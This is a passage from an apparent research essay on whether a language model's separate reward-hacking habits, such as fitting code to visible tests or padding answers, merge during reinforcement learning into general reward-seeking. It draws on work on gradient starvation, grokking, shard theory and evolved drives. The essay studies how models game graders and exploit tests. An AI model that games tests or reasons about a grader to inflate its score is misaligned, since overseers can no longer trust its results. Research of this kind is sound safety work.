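If each attempt passes independently with probability p, the chance that a group of 16 includes both passes and failures is 81% when p is 0.9, 15% when p is 0.99 and under 2% when p is 0.999. If a model first starts reasoning about the grader when its habits already pass 99% of the time, that reasoning has few chances to help and can raise the pass rate by at most one percentage point.

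Networks that learn from labelled examples show a related effect. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named it gradient starvation, because the most frequent features in the data leave too little gradient for the network to learn the rarer ones properly. The usual loss for two-class problems weights each example's gradient by 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the margin by which the network favours the correct class. This weight falls from 0.5 when m is 0 to 0.018 when m is 4, so once one feature has produced a margin of 4, a second feature that also identifies the class is learned with about 1/28 of the original weight.

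Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, defined the effect precisely. Feature i starves feature j if

dzⱼ*/d(sᵢ²) < 0

where sᵢ is the strength of feature i in the training data and zⱼ* is the trained network's response to feature j. They proved that the stronger of two coupled features starves the weaker one in a simplified, linearised network with two classes. In a demonstration, a network used both coordinates of a set of points to separate two classes. When the researchers shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training didn't help.

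Fitting the visible tests could likewise deprive reasoning about the grader of training signal. But developers have good reason not to keep training on solved tasks. *COPO* (2025) reports that training stagnates when a model has mastered the easy problems and never solves the hard ones. It notes that the DAPO method filters out groups whose answers all pass or all fail. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists other remedies, such as predicting which questions will be uninformative and skipping them. These methods concentrate training on tasks where the model's habits sometimes fail. Patching an exploit has a similar effect. If developers hide the tests a model has been fitting, its pass rate falls and its groups contain failures again.

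The restored signal favours whatever raises the score on the new tasks, which could be a fourth local habit. It favours a general judgement about the grader only if that judgement raises the score more than the available alternatives do. If the new tasks are so hard that every answer fails, there is again no signal.

### The cost of reasoning about the grader

Working out how a grader behaves takes more computation than following a rote habit. In *Physics of RL*, Meinke describes reward-seeking as always advantageous during training, but a footnote excludes speed penalties, such as deductions for long written reasoning.

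In the earlier example, general code passed 60% of the hidden-test tasks and code fitted to the visible tests passed 40%. If hidden tests determine the score on a fraction h of tasks, a model that always identifies correctly which tests will be used scores an average of 0.2h more per task, before any deductions, than one that always fits its code to the visible tests. If identifying the tests takes 300 extra tokens and the developers deduct 0.02 per 100 tokens, the model loses 0.06 per task. Its net score is therefore higher only if hidden tests determine the score on more than 30% of tasks.

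On tasks that the habits already solve, a length penalty can lower an answer's advantage as much as failing would. If all four answers in a group pass and one includes those 300 tokens of reasoning about the grader, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.94. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the longer answer has an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it had failed and the other three had passed. Without the penalty, the group would have produced no update. Leaving out the division, as Liu and colleagues recommend, shrinks the longer answer's advantage to −0.045.

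However, the deduction applies only to written tokens, and a model might assess the grader internally while reading the task. Some of the separate habits also use tokens. For example, a model that knows the rubric doesn't mention running time can leave out the paragraph about it. On a long software project, 300 tokens is a tiny share of the total, and finding out early which tests count could save far more. A commenter on Meinke's post who wanted him to include a cost term noted that either strategy could have the lower cost in a given environment. Length penalties should therefore protect rote habits mainly on short tasks with predictable scoring.

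### Learning which habit belongs where

Separate habits don't have to interfere with one another if the model learns when to use each. Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning teaches this timing well. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared nine reasoning models with the base models they came from. They identified 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step in each model, such as checking a result or backtracking. For each kind, they found a vector that makes the base model take that kind of step when added to its internal activity.

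They then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text. Wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activity determined which vector to add. For the four models trained purely by reinforcement learning, the hybrid closed about 76% of the performance gap between the base and reasoning models, while steering only about 5–12% of tokens. For models that had learned from another model's written reasoning, it closed about 11%. Venhoff and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has. But they had fitted the vectors to the reasoning model's own next tokens, so adding them may have given the base model more than timing.

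*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for backtracking. The researchers derived one vector from a base model and another from its reasoning version. The two vectors pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.74), but adding either one made only the reasoning model backtrack.

A coding model could likewise learn to fit its code to the tests in one kind of folder and pad its answers in another. It could choose between these behaviours by incidental cues, such as the folder layout, or by judging what the grader checks. In the second case, the behaviours could stay separate even though one reward-seeking judgement chose between them. The hybrid experiment doesn't show which kind of rule a model would learn for exploits, because it used mathematics problems and the researchers designed the hybrid with a single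 selector.

### How little reinforcement learning changes

Merging the heuristics might seem to require changing much of the model, and reinforcement learning appears to change little of it. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) found that it changed only about 5–30% of a model's parameters. Repeating the training while updating only those parameters produced almost the same model.

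Later work showed that much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Developers commonly store parameters in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Using a measure suited to this format, *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that between 8% and 64% of parameters had changed. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that training a model in a more precise format removed the sparsity without changing the model's performance.

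*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) explains why most parameters appear unchanged after each training step. About 99% of parameters have a nonzero gradient at each step, but an update has to be larger than about 1/256 of a parameter's size to change its bfloat16 value, so about 99% of values stay the same. The training software keeps a more precise copy of the parameters, where small changes accumulate until some are large enough to change the bfloat16 value. A parameter that appears unchanged may therefore have been receiving small updates throughout training, so the count of unchanged parameters is weak evidence about whether old habits are safe.

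Experiments that deliberately limit how many parameters are trained give better evidence that a small change is enough. In *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026) measured how sensitive a 1.7-billion-parameter model's answers were to each parameter before training. Training only the most sensitive 0.1% produced 85% of the improvement that full training gave on a set of mathematics problems, and training the most sensitive 5% produced 99%. Training random sets of the same size did much worse. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) brought an 8-billion-parameter model to 91% accuracy on GSM8K by training only 13 parameters.

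Thirteen numbers can hardly contain a new method of arithmetic, so the training must mostly have redirected abilities the model already had. This supports the kind of reuse that gradual assembly requires, because connecting an existing concept of assessment to existing coding skills could also be a small change. But turning on one local habit in one environment could be an equally small change.

Shenfeld and colleagues give a more direct reason to expect old habits to survive. They found that, among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends towards those closest to the starting model, as measured by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers. When they used reinforcement learning to train a model on mathematics, chemistry and tool use in separate runs, it kept nearly all its performance on unrelated benchmarks, while supervised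 training to the same level caused substantial losses. A coding model trained in a new environment might similarly learn one more habit and keep the other three unchanged.

However, KL divergence only measures differences between models' outputs. If one general circuit replaced three special-purpose ones without changing the outputs, the divergence would be zero. The tendency to stay close to the starting model therefore works against a merger that changes behaviour on familiar tasks, but not against one that only reorganises the network.

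*Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like separation in the parameters. Combining two models trained in separate reinforcement learning runs produced a model that performed worse than the pair's average, whereas combining two models from supervised training improved performance. The reinforcement learning updates were nearly perpendicular in every layer. But the models in each pair had both trained on mathematics, so perpendicular updates don't show that the skills were different. Habits learned within a single run also have to share parameters during training, which models trained in separate runs don't.

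### Goals that persist from early training

The order of training could also keep the heuristics separate. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small agents to find objects in mazes. Each object had one of three colours and one of four shapes. Twelve agents learned to find a single kind of object, and 96 others went through a second stage of training with a new goal. Further runs with distracting objects brought the total to 298 agents.

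The researchers tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, including some objects with a colour or shape that no goal had used, and recorded which object it reached first in each of 100 mazes per pair. The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. A single score for each object, similar to a chess rating, predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores.

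Goals from the first stage persisted. An agent that had learned to find blue diamonds and then crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and the new feature less. For example, an agent that moved from red diamonds to red crosses valued the cross shape far less than an agent trained only on red crosses. Brown and Young connect this to gradient starvation. An agent that already goes to red objects can find the red cross without needing to learn its shape.

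To predict such preferences from the training history, they developed a method called latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden values, w, and simulates how training would change them. An object's value to the agent is

v = φ · Sw

where φ lists the object's features as ones and zeros. The matrix S determines how quickly the agent comes to value each feature and how much training on one feature affects another. The probability that the agent goes to the object, when it is the only one in the maze, is eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). Simulated training on a goal moves w in the direction Sᵀφ until the goal's value reaches a fixed target, 1/τ. If w₀ is the starting point, the result is

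w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ · Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

The next stage starts from the values already learned. For example, suppose S has no effect, so an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and the target is 4. Training on red diamonds gives red and diamond a value of 2 each. A red cross is then already worth 2, so a second stage of training on red crosses adds only 2 more, split equally between red and cross. Red ends at 3, diamond stays at 2, and cross reaches only 1. Without the first stage, cross would have reached 2.

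The method used one set of 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents and predicted the direction of about 88% of clear preferences. Its average error was 0.151, compared with 0.204 for a version that used only the last training stage and 0.368 for uniform guessing. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, at 0.153, so the agents' preferences depended heavily on what they had trained on and only slightly on the order. The agents were small, and each had at most two training stages and one random seed.

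The accumulation of old and new goals resembles a bundle of habits more than a merger. But the agents in these mazes had no reason to represent a grader, and the same mechanism could favour reward-seeking in a model that already represents one. In the example, red gains value at every stage because every goal is red. After two more stages, on red plus signs and red rings, red would have a value of 3.75, while the ring shape would have only 0.25. If a language model has a concept of what the grader checks, and that concept is active and useful in every environment, the concept could gain value at every stage as red does. Early goals would then work against merging only if the features they share are local.

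### Shard theory

In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, first as an account of human values. It predicts that reinforcement will produce a collection of "shards", each of which influences decisions in situations like those where reward strengthened it. The coding model's test-fitting would be one shard, active around test files, and its padding would be another, active when it writes explanations. Several shards can influence the same decision, and a capable agent can make plans that serve many of them, so its behaviour need not look disorganised. Under shard theory, a lasting collection of partly independent motivations is therefore the default outcome, and a single drive to get reward is a special case.

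The theory leaves open how broad a shard's context can be. Every task in reinforcement learning involves grading, so a shard that responds to signs of grading could be active and gain strength in almost every environment. If it came to outweigh the others, the model would be reward-seeking in training even though the narrower shards still existed. The model might then differ from one with a single reward-seeking drive only where the signs of grading are absent.

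### Training conditions that favour separate habits

The habits are most likely to stay separate when:

- they already pass nearly every task, and developers don't add harder tasks or patch the exploits;
- each environment has a fixed way of scoring and incidental features that make it easy to recognise;
- the model can't find out how an unfamiliar task is scored, or often misreads the evidence;
- tasks are short, and the length penalty exceeds what a judgement about the grader would add to the score;
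- the model trains on a few narrow environments first, and the habits it learns there still work in later ones.

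## Why did animal drives not merge into a drive to leave offspring?

Natural selection also strengthened many separate drives, such as hunger, lust, parental care and the pursuit of status, because each led animals to leave more offspring. These could in principle have merged into a single drive to leave offspring, with eating, mating and caring for young as means to that end. Animals don't appear to have such a drive, and even people, who can understand reproductive success, rarely organise their lives around it.

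If reinforcement learning resembles natural selection, the fact that animal drives stayed separate is evidence that a language model's heuristics will not merge into reward-seeking. The strength of this evidence depends on why the drives stayed separate and whether the same reasons apply to a language model.

### Adaptation-executers

An animal's fitness is, roughly, its success in passing on its genes, both through its own offspring and through relatives it helps. In *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), Tooby and Cosmides argued that animals carry out adaptations rather than pursue fitness. Adaptations are mechanisms that selection built because they solved recurring problems in past environments, and they keep working the same way whether or not they still help. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes their best-known summary, that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers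 rather than as fitness-maximizers".

The argument is that an animal can't observe how an action will affect its fitness, because the effect comes much later. It has to rely on cues that went with fitness in the past, such as sweetness in food. Growing up together is another such cue. Children who grow up together from infancy tend to feel no sexual interest in each other later, which prevented incest among our ancestors because such children were often siblings. Unrelated children raised together in small groups on Israeli kibbutzim also avoided each other as partners, although their fitness didn't require it.

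Tooby and Cosmides concluded that an all-purpose fitness maximiser could not exist. A decision rule needs cues, and a cue that predicts success in one environment can predict failure in another, so no cue is informative in every possible environment. Symons (1990) agreed in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, comparing a mind governed by the rule "maximise your offspring" to a chess program whose only rule is "win".

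The impossibility argument rules out a perfect maximiser of offspring but not a rough one. Our ancestors lived in a tiny fraction of all possible environments, and children are easy to count. A person could want as many surviving children as possible and use ordinary planning to get them, much as a chess program combines the goal of winning with a method of searching for moves. So the argument can't fully explain why selection didn't produce a strong, general desire to maximise surviving children.

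### Supernormal stimuli and contraception

The ethologist Niko Tinbergen studied how animals respond to artificial cues. Herring gull chicks peck at a red spot on a parent's bill to get food, and they pecked even more at a thin red rod with white bands. Oystercatchers tried to sit on a dummy egg far larger than their own. Exaggerated cues that provoke a stronger response than the natural ones are called supernormal stimuli.

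People make similar cues for themselves. Tooby and Cosmides list saccharin, which is sweet but provides no nutrition, and erotica, which shows potential partners without any chance of children. The LessWrong Wiki points out that if taste tracked fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

Drugs can have the same effect and do much more harm. Symons describes R. C. Bailey's fieldwork among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who had recently begun to use tobacco and cannabis. About half the men and a third of the women smoked, and it visibly damaged their health. Some walked four and a half hours to a village, worked two hours for a 12-hour supply, and walked back the same day. Men who smoked tended to have fewer possessions, and men with fewer possessions were less likely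 to marry.

A supernormal stimulus could also fool an animal that did want offspring, since a bird might mistake the giant egg for an especially good one. Contraception is better evidence because people who use it know what it does. Symons argues that most people in industrial societies consciously choose to have far fewer children than they could, and that they know they could have more because they have seen couples of ordinary means raise very large families. The Hutterites, a religious community in North America, averaged more than ten children per family for years, and Tooby and Cosmides observe that hardly anyone outside the community imitated them. Many poorer families in the same societies also raise large numbers of healthy children, which is evidence against the idea that small families leave more descendants in the long run because each child does much better.

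These cases resemble Højmark and colleagues' belief-changing test for reward-seeking. People have accurate beliefs about what would increase their number of offspring, but most don't act on those beliefs.

### The case for flexible pursuit of fitness

Human behavioural ecologists study how people's behaviour affects their reproduction under different conditions, and some have defended a view closer to fitness maximisation. Austin Hughes, whom Tooby and Cosmides quote, held that people can read their social environment, determine with reasonable certainty which strategy will maximise their fitness, and adopt it. Robin Dunbar suggested that different social systems could all come from applying one rule, such as maximising the number of offspring reared to maturity, in different circumstances. Alexander (1990) made the more modest claim that selection shaped the patterning of learning as well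 as the ability to learn, so that people tend to learn to make appropriate cultural decisions. People could learn this way without having offspring as a goal.

Most of the evidence for this view comes from field studies. Napoleon Chagnon found that among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, men who had killed had more children on average than other men of similar age. Crook and Crook concluded from reproductive records that marriages between one woman and several husbands increased fitness in some of the conditions Tibetans have faced.

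Symons argues that the Yanomamö correlation, which he does not dispute, reveals little about psychology, because Yanomamö men might just copy successful people and pursue whatever their culture values. He also objects that the conditions behind the Tibetan marriages included landlords, governments and taxation, which are too recent for selection to have built a mechanism for dealing with them. This partly helps the other side, because people who adjust well to taxes must be guided by something flexible. But they could adjust just as well by flexibly pursuing wealth, security and status, without any drive to leave offspring.

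The human population grew from about five million to five billion in ten thousand years, so people have certainly reproduced successfully. Tooby and Cosmides attribute most or all of this growth to better food production and public health, which could hide the failure of many other mechanisms. They also discuss a hypothesis by Paul Turke and Patricia Draper that a prosperous woman who lives far from her relatives may have fewer children because the mechanism that gauges her resources responds to the size of her family network, not to her income. Her behaviour would adjust to her circumstances, but through a cue that was more reliable in the past.

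### A common currency in the brain

Separate drives can conflict. A hungry animal that sees a predator can't eat and flee at the same time, so it has to prioritize. One proposal is that the brain rates all its options on a single scale of value, a "common currency", and chooses the highest. This would be a partial merger, in which the drives remain distinct but compete on the same scale.

Levy and Glimcher reviewed 13 brain-imaging studies of this idea in 2012. According to a summary, *The root of all value* (2014), activity in a region at the front of the brain rose with how much people valued money, food, social rewards or the sight of attractive faces. That could happen without a shared scale, so Levy and Glimcher set a stricter test, in which two different rewards that a person finds equally desirable should produce equal activity. Two studies found evidence of this, one comparing money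 with time spent looking at attractive faces and the other comparing money with food. In both, brain activity matched the exchange rate that people's choices implied. However, every study in the review used money as a reward, so they don't show whether the brain compares other rewards, such as food and safety, in the same way.

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) doubted that the brain routinely uses such a scale. Someone who is very thirsty can choose an orange over a car without calculating the value of either. People can also consistently prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no single scale would produce. Brain activity that rises with value might instead reflect attention or preparation for movement. Hayden and Niv proposed that the brain often directly learns tendencies to act, as policy gradient methods do.

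Sripada (2026) replied in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* that policy gradient methods also use a common currency, but during learning. Rewards from different sources add up to one number, which raises or lowers the probability of actions. The agent doesn't need that number when it later acts. Likewise, GRPO's updates use a single scale for a repaired program and a well-written essay, but the model need not have such a scale when it writes its answer.

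Sripada also argues that when two decision systems in the brain disagree, a common currency can help the brain choose which to follow, based on how accurate, fast and demanding each has been. The systems don't have to merge or even produce comparable outputs. The coding model's three habits could stay separate in the same way.

Even if the brain values food, money and social approval on a common scale, nothing in this research suggests that the scale measures expected offspring. Separate drives may therefore come under shared control without forming a drive to leave offspring. A language model could likewise come to weigh its habits on a single scale that measures something other than what the grader rewards, such as how finished the work looks.

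### When evolved networks stay modular

Simulations can test whether selection keeps functions separate, at least in small networks. A network is modular if its connections are dense within clusters and sparse between them. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon reported that networks evolving towards a constant goal usually did not become modular. When the goal kept changing but always combined the same sub-goals, the networks evolved a module for each sub-goal, and later changes mostly rewired the connections between modules. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* reports that under a constant goal, even a modular network soon evolved connections that increased its fitness and made it less modular. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) explored the mechanism mathematically in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, including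 why varying goals can speed up evolution.

*The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) found that penalising connections in evolving networks can produce modules even when the goal never changes. The networks had to detect whether a certain kind of pattern appeared on both the left and right sides of an eight-pixel "retina". In one set of 50 runs, selection favoured only correct answers. In another, it also favoured shorter connections, though this criterion applied only 25% of the time.

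After 25,000 generations, the median score on a standard measure of modularity was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. The best division of the network into two modules separated the left inputs from the right ones in 56% of runs with the cost and in none without it. The researchers then took networks that had solved the task perfectly and changed the goal to reporting a pattern on either side. Networks with the connection cost needed a median of 3 generations to adapt, compared with 65 for the others.

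The researchers also found perfect solutions at every level of modularity, so selection for performance alone would not favor separate parts. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* proposes that modules also evolve when one genome has to produce new patterns of gene activity in some conditions while preserving old patterns in others. But modularity did not evolve under any combination of parameters in the gene-network model of *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*.

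Modules in a network are not the same as separate motives. The retina networks had to combine the results from the left and right sides into one answer, and *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) found that penalizing connections also led networks to arrange modules in a hierarchy. Language models usually have a fixed set of connections, and training penalizes their use little or not at all, so this source of modularity is weak. Varied training tasks are closer to the changing goals that Kashtan and Alon used. If many tasks share the sub-goal of working out what the grader checks, Kashtan and Alon's result suggests that this sub-goal could become its own module, with changeable connections to the skills for each task. That module would be only one part of reward-seeking.

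### Do the same reasons apply to language models?

One explanation for the separate drives is that our ancestors had no concept of fitness, so selection had no thoughts about reproductive success to favour. Language models, by contrast, learn about grading from their training text before reinforcement learning begins, which weakens the analogy considerably. People have had a scientific concept of fitness for only a few generations, so modern birth rates can't show how selection would have acted on a concept that was there from the start. They do show that understanding what selection favours is not enough to make people pursue it, and that part of the analogy still applies to a model that knows about graders.

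Another explanation is that feedback came once per lifetime. A population of 10,000 breeding adults over 80,000 generations, or about two million years, would still provide feedback on 800 million lives, far more than the 5.3 million answers in DeepSeek-AI's run. But selection responds only to the combined result of all the choices in a life, and a person who makes one decision a minute for 16 hours a day makes about 14 million in 40 years. GRPO also gives one score to a whole answer, but an answer is much shorter than a life. The difference shrinks when a model works for hours before it receives a score.

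Natural selection changes which genes are common, and those genes have to build a new brain in every generation. If an ancestor had reasoned her way to having more children, her success would have strengthened that reasoning in her descendants only through genes that made it more likely. A gradient update instead changes the same network that produced the answer, so it can directly strengthen a thought about the grader that was active at the time. This is probably the most important difference between evolution and training, and it makes animal drives weaker evidence that reward-seeking won't develop.

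The explanation that applies best to language models is that responding to local cues was enough to produce offspring. Before reliable contraception, lust and parental care produced children without any separate wish for them, so such a wish would have added little. Similarly, a drive to seek reward would add little to a language model if each of its training environments has a fixed scoring method and its habits already earn nearly full reward.

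The analogy is weaker when developers vary the scoring or patch exploits. A model can often read a test file or rubric that shows what will count, whereas an animal had no comparable description of what would increase its fitness. Contraception is somewhat like a patch, because it breaks the link between lust and offspring. If people used it for thousands of generations, any inherited tendency to want children would probably spread. Even then, people would have a drive to have children rather than a drive for fitness itself, just as patching a model's exploits might make it interested in whatever checks it can see.

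Learning during an animal's lifetime may be a better comparison than natural selection, because it is closer to reinforcement learning and comes partly from reward signals in the animal's own brain. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* gives the example of its author, who got his hunger drive from evolution but worked out for himself how to open the fridge and eat a slice of cheese. On this comparison, a reward-seeking model corresponds to a person who pursues their brain's reward signal, rather than one who tries to have many children.

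People pursue the rewards that train their own brains to some extent. Tooby and Cosmides describe narcotics as a way to produce highs that once came only from activities that promoted fitness, and the Efe smokers planned whole days around getting drugs. But a person can want a drug without representing a reward signal and choosing whatever raises it, and many people deliberately avoid addictive drugs. So people rarely pursue reproductive success as such, but they sometimes pursue and sometimes avoid the rewards that train their brains.

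## Do neural networks replace special-purpose circuits with general ones?

Small neural networks sometimes replace many special-purpose computations with a single general one, and researchers have tracked the change step by step. The best-known case is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. Large language models, by contrast, have kept collections of narrow heuristics for arithmetic throughout training. The reason for this difference is relevant to whether the coding model's three habits would merge.

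### From memorised sums to one algorithm

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to add numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 = 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, going through them 40,000 times. The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about the 10,000th pass, when it rose to nearly 100%.

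The researchers then worked out from the network's parameters how it was adding. It places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles, much as people add hours on a clock. It gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Here a and b are the numbers to add, k takes five whole-number values, and αₖ is the weight on each cosine. Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. Each cosine also equals 0.998 for two wrong answers, but these are different for each k, so the sum is largest when c is the right answer.

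To see when this circuit formed, the researchers removed the five components from the outputs of earlier checkpoints and measured how much worse the network did on its training pairs. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the removal hurt performance more and more, although the intact network's performance hardly changed on either training pairs or new ones. The network was coming to rely on the new circuit for sums it had already memorised. The memorised answers faded between passes 9,400 and 14,000, and accuracy on new pairs jumped only then.

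The general circuit therefore began to form long before it showed in the network's behaviour. If a coding model's habits merged in the same way, its answers to familiar tasks might not show it.

The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes grokking as the controlled setting where researchers have most completely tracked how a mechanism develops during training. Researchers usually have to understand the finished mechanism first, then look for it in earlier checkpoints.

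### Why the general circuit wins

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the takeover by what each circuit costs. Training minimises

L = L_data + (α/2)‖θ‖²

The first term falls as the network becomes more confident in the right answers, which usually takes larger parameters. The second term is weight decay, a penalty on the total size of the parameters θ, and α sets its strength. One circuit is more efficient than another if it produces equally confident answers with smaller parameters. Once two circuits both get every training example right, training can still lower L by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

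A memorising circuit has to store something for each example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows. A general circuit handles new examples without storing anything more, so it should be the more efficient of the two above some critical training set size. Grokking is delayed because the general circuit takes longer to learn. In a simulation, the delay vanished when both circuits were equally quick to learn, and the general circuit never grew when it was the less efficient one.

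Experiments confirmed two new predictions of this account. In "ungrokking", Varma and colleagues took a network that had learned the general algorithm and continued training it on a small part of the same data. When that part was below a critical size, the network's accuracy on other pairs fell from 100% to almost zero, regardless of the strength of the weight decay. In "semi-grokking", some networks trained on sets near the critical size ended up with a mixture of the two circuits. This was rare, with at least six clear cases in 200 runs. One of these networks reached 83% accuracy on new pairs.

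The same reasoning gives a rough condition for merging habits. Suppose each local habit adds an amount c to the squared size of the parameters, and a general judgement about the grader adds g. With M environments, the separate habits cost Mc, so the general judgement is cheaper when

M > g/c

If the judgement incurs the same weight penalty as 20 habits, weight decay favours it once there are more than 20 environments. This assumes that the habits share no parameters and that the judgement makes them all unnecessary. In practice the model would still need some local skill in each environment, so the penalty would fall by less. Ungrokking suggests that the model could also return to separate habits if developers later trained it on only a few environments.

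Reinforcement learning lacks much of the pressure that drives grokking. In Nanda and colleagues' network, weight decay removed 0.1% of each parameter at every step. Over the 8,000 steps in which the general circuit formed, that would shrink a parameter to about 0.03% of its size if no gradient counteracted it. The ordinary training loss also keeps falling as the network grows more confident, even after every answer is right, whereas the reward contributes nothing to a GRPO update once every attempt passes. Two habits that both earn full reward could then coexist for a long time, because only weak weight decay would favor one over the other.

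Varma and colleagues point out that their explanation depends on weight decay, although other researchers have seen grokking without it. They suspect that gradient descent alone has a similar but weaker effect. Their explanation also requires a clear gap between the memorising and general circuits, but they expect realistic tasks to involve many kinds of circuit that differ in speed and efficiency.

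### A threshold in the number of tasks

Training on many tasks can also lead a network to a general solution. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on tasks that were each defined by a hidden list of eight coefficients, w. The network saw up to 16 inputs x with outputs y = w · x plus noise, and had to predict each output from the examples before it. The training tasks came from a fixed set of M.

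A network can do this by learning the M tasks and working out which of them fits the examples. The best estimate of this kind is a weighted average of the known coefficient lists,

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ,  where  pᵢ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ · xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The weight pᵢ is large if task i fits the examples seen so far. Alternatively, the network can estimate the coefficients from the examples alone, by a standard method called ridge regression:

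ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

The rows of X are the inputs given so far, y lists their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression does slightly worse on the training tasks but works on tasks that were not used in training.

With few training tasks, the networks behaved like the specialised solution, and with many they behaved like ridge regression, the general method. The switch came between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below that threshold, more training on the same tasks brought the networks closer to the specialised solution. Above it, more training brought them closer to ridge regression, even though the specialised solution would have given a lower training loss.

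This fits Meinke's prediction that enough variety favours a general strategy, though these networks learned from correct answers rather than reward. A coding model could similarly learn either to recognise each familiar grader or to infer from the available evidence what any grader will check.

A model that looks general at one checkpoint can become more specialised with further training, which is the reverse of the order in grokking. Smaller networks had a threshold of about 2,900 tasks. When trained on about 1,000 tasks or fewer, they first moved towards ridge regression and then away from it as they learned the individual tasks.

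Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, as expected from circuit efficiency. Making the small networks deeper or wider raised it, presumably because they could hold more separate solutions. A language model with billions of parameters can hold a great many local habits, so its threshold could be far higher. However, the threshold grew only about fourfold, from 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁶ tasks, when the number of coefficients increased from 8 to 32, even though the range of possible tasks grew far more.

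### Arithmetic with a bag of heuristics

Language models do ordinary arithmetic in a less unified way. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), using prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To find which parts of a model mattered, they replaced each part's activity, one at a time, with its activity on a different arithmetic prompt and measured how the answer's probability changed. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough for correct answers.

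Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One activated when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of numbers in that range. Others responded to features of a single number, such as whether it was even. The model could answer 226 − 68 because many neurons each made 158 slightly more likely, though none computed the answer alone. The researchers could assign 91% of the important neurons to rules like these. When they disabled all the neurons for one rule, the other rules still contributed to the answer, but accuracy on the problems to which the disabled rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%.

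They then looked for signs that one mechanism had replaced another during training, using checkpoints of the model Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000, when it first did arithmetic well, to step 143,000. The heuristics built up gradually. At each checkpoint, neurons that kept the same role until the end accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution to performance. Disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so no other mechanism could do the arithmetic in their place.

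This is strong evidence that neural networks don't automatically replace special-purpose circuits with general ones. Llama 3 8B still made mistakes that a proper algorithm would have avoided, but training had not produced one. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that models may learn simple rules early and keep reinforcing them, much as early habits persist in reinforcement learning.

Nikankin and colleagues also note that their models read a number like 226 as a single token, which may make it harder to learn the digit-by-digit methods that people use. The contrast with grokking is only partial, because other researchers have found that language models use wave-like features for addition, similar to those in the modular network, and Nikankin and colleagues accept these as part of the mechanism. It is unclear which difference matters most. Rules that each cover a range of sums also fall between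 pure memorisation and a full algorithm, whereas Varma and colleagues' explanation depends on there being nothing in between.

A coding model might likewise infer what its grader rewards from many partial cues, such as file names, the word "expected" and the layout of a rubric. If these cues fed into one belief about what earns the score, and that belief guided the model's behaviour, its dispositions would have merged into reward-seeking even though no single circuit had replaced the ones that detect the cues.

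### Narrow and general solutions in fine-tuning

The networks described so far learned from scratch, or nearly so. A language model already has many general concepts when it begins reinforcement learning, which may change whether it learns a general or a special-purpose solution first. The clearest evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

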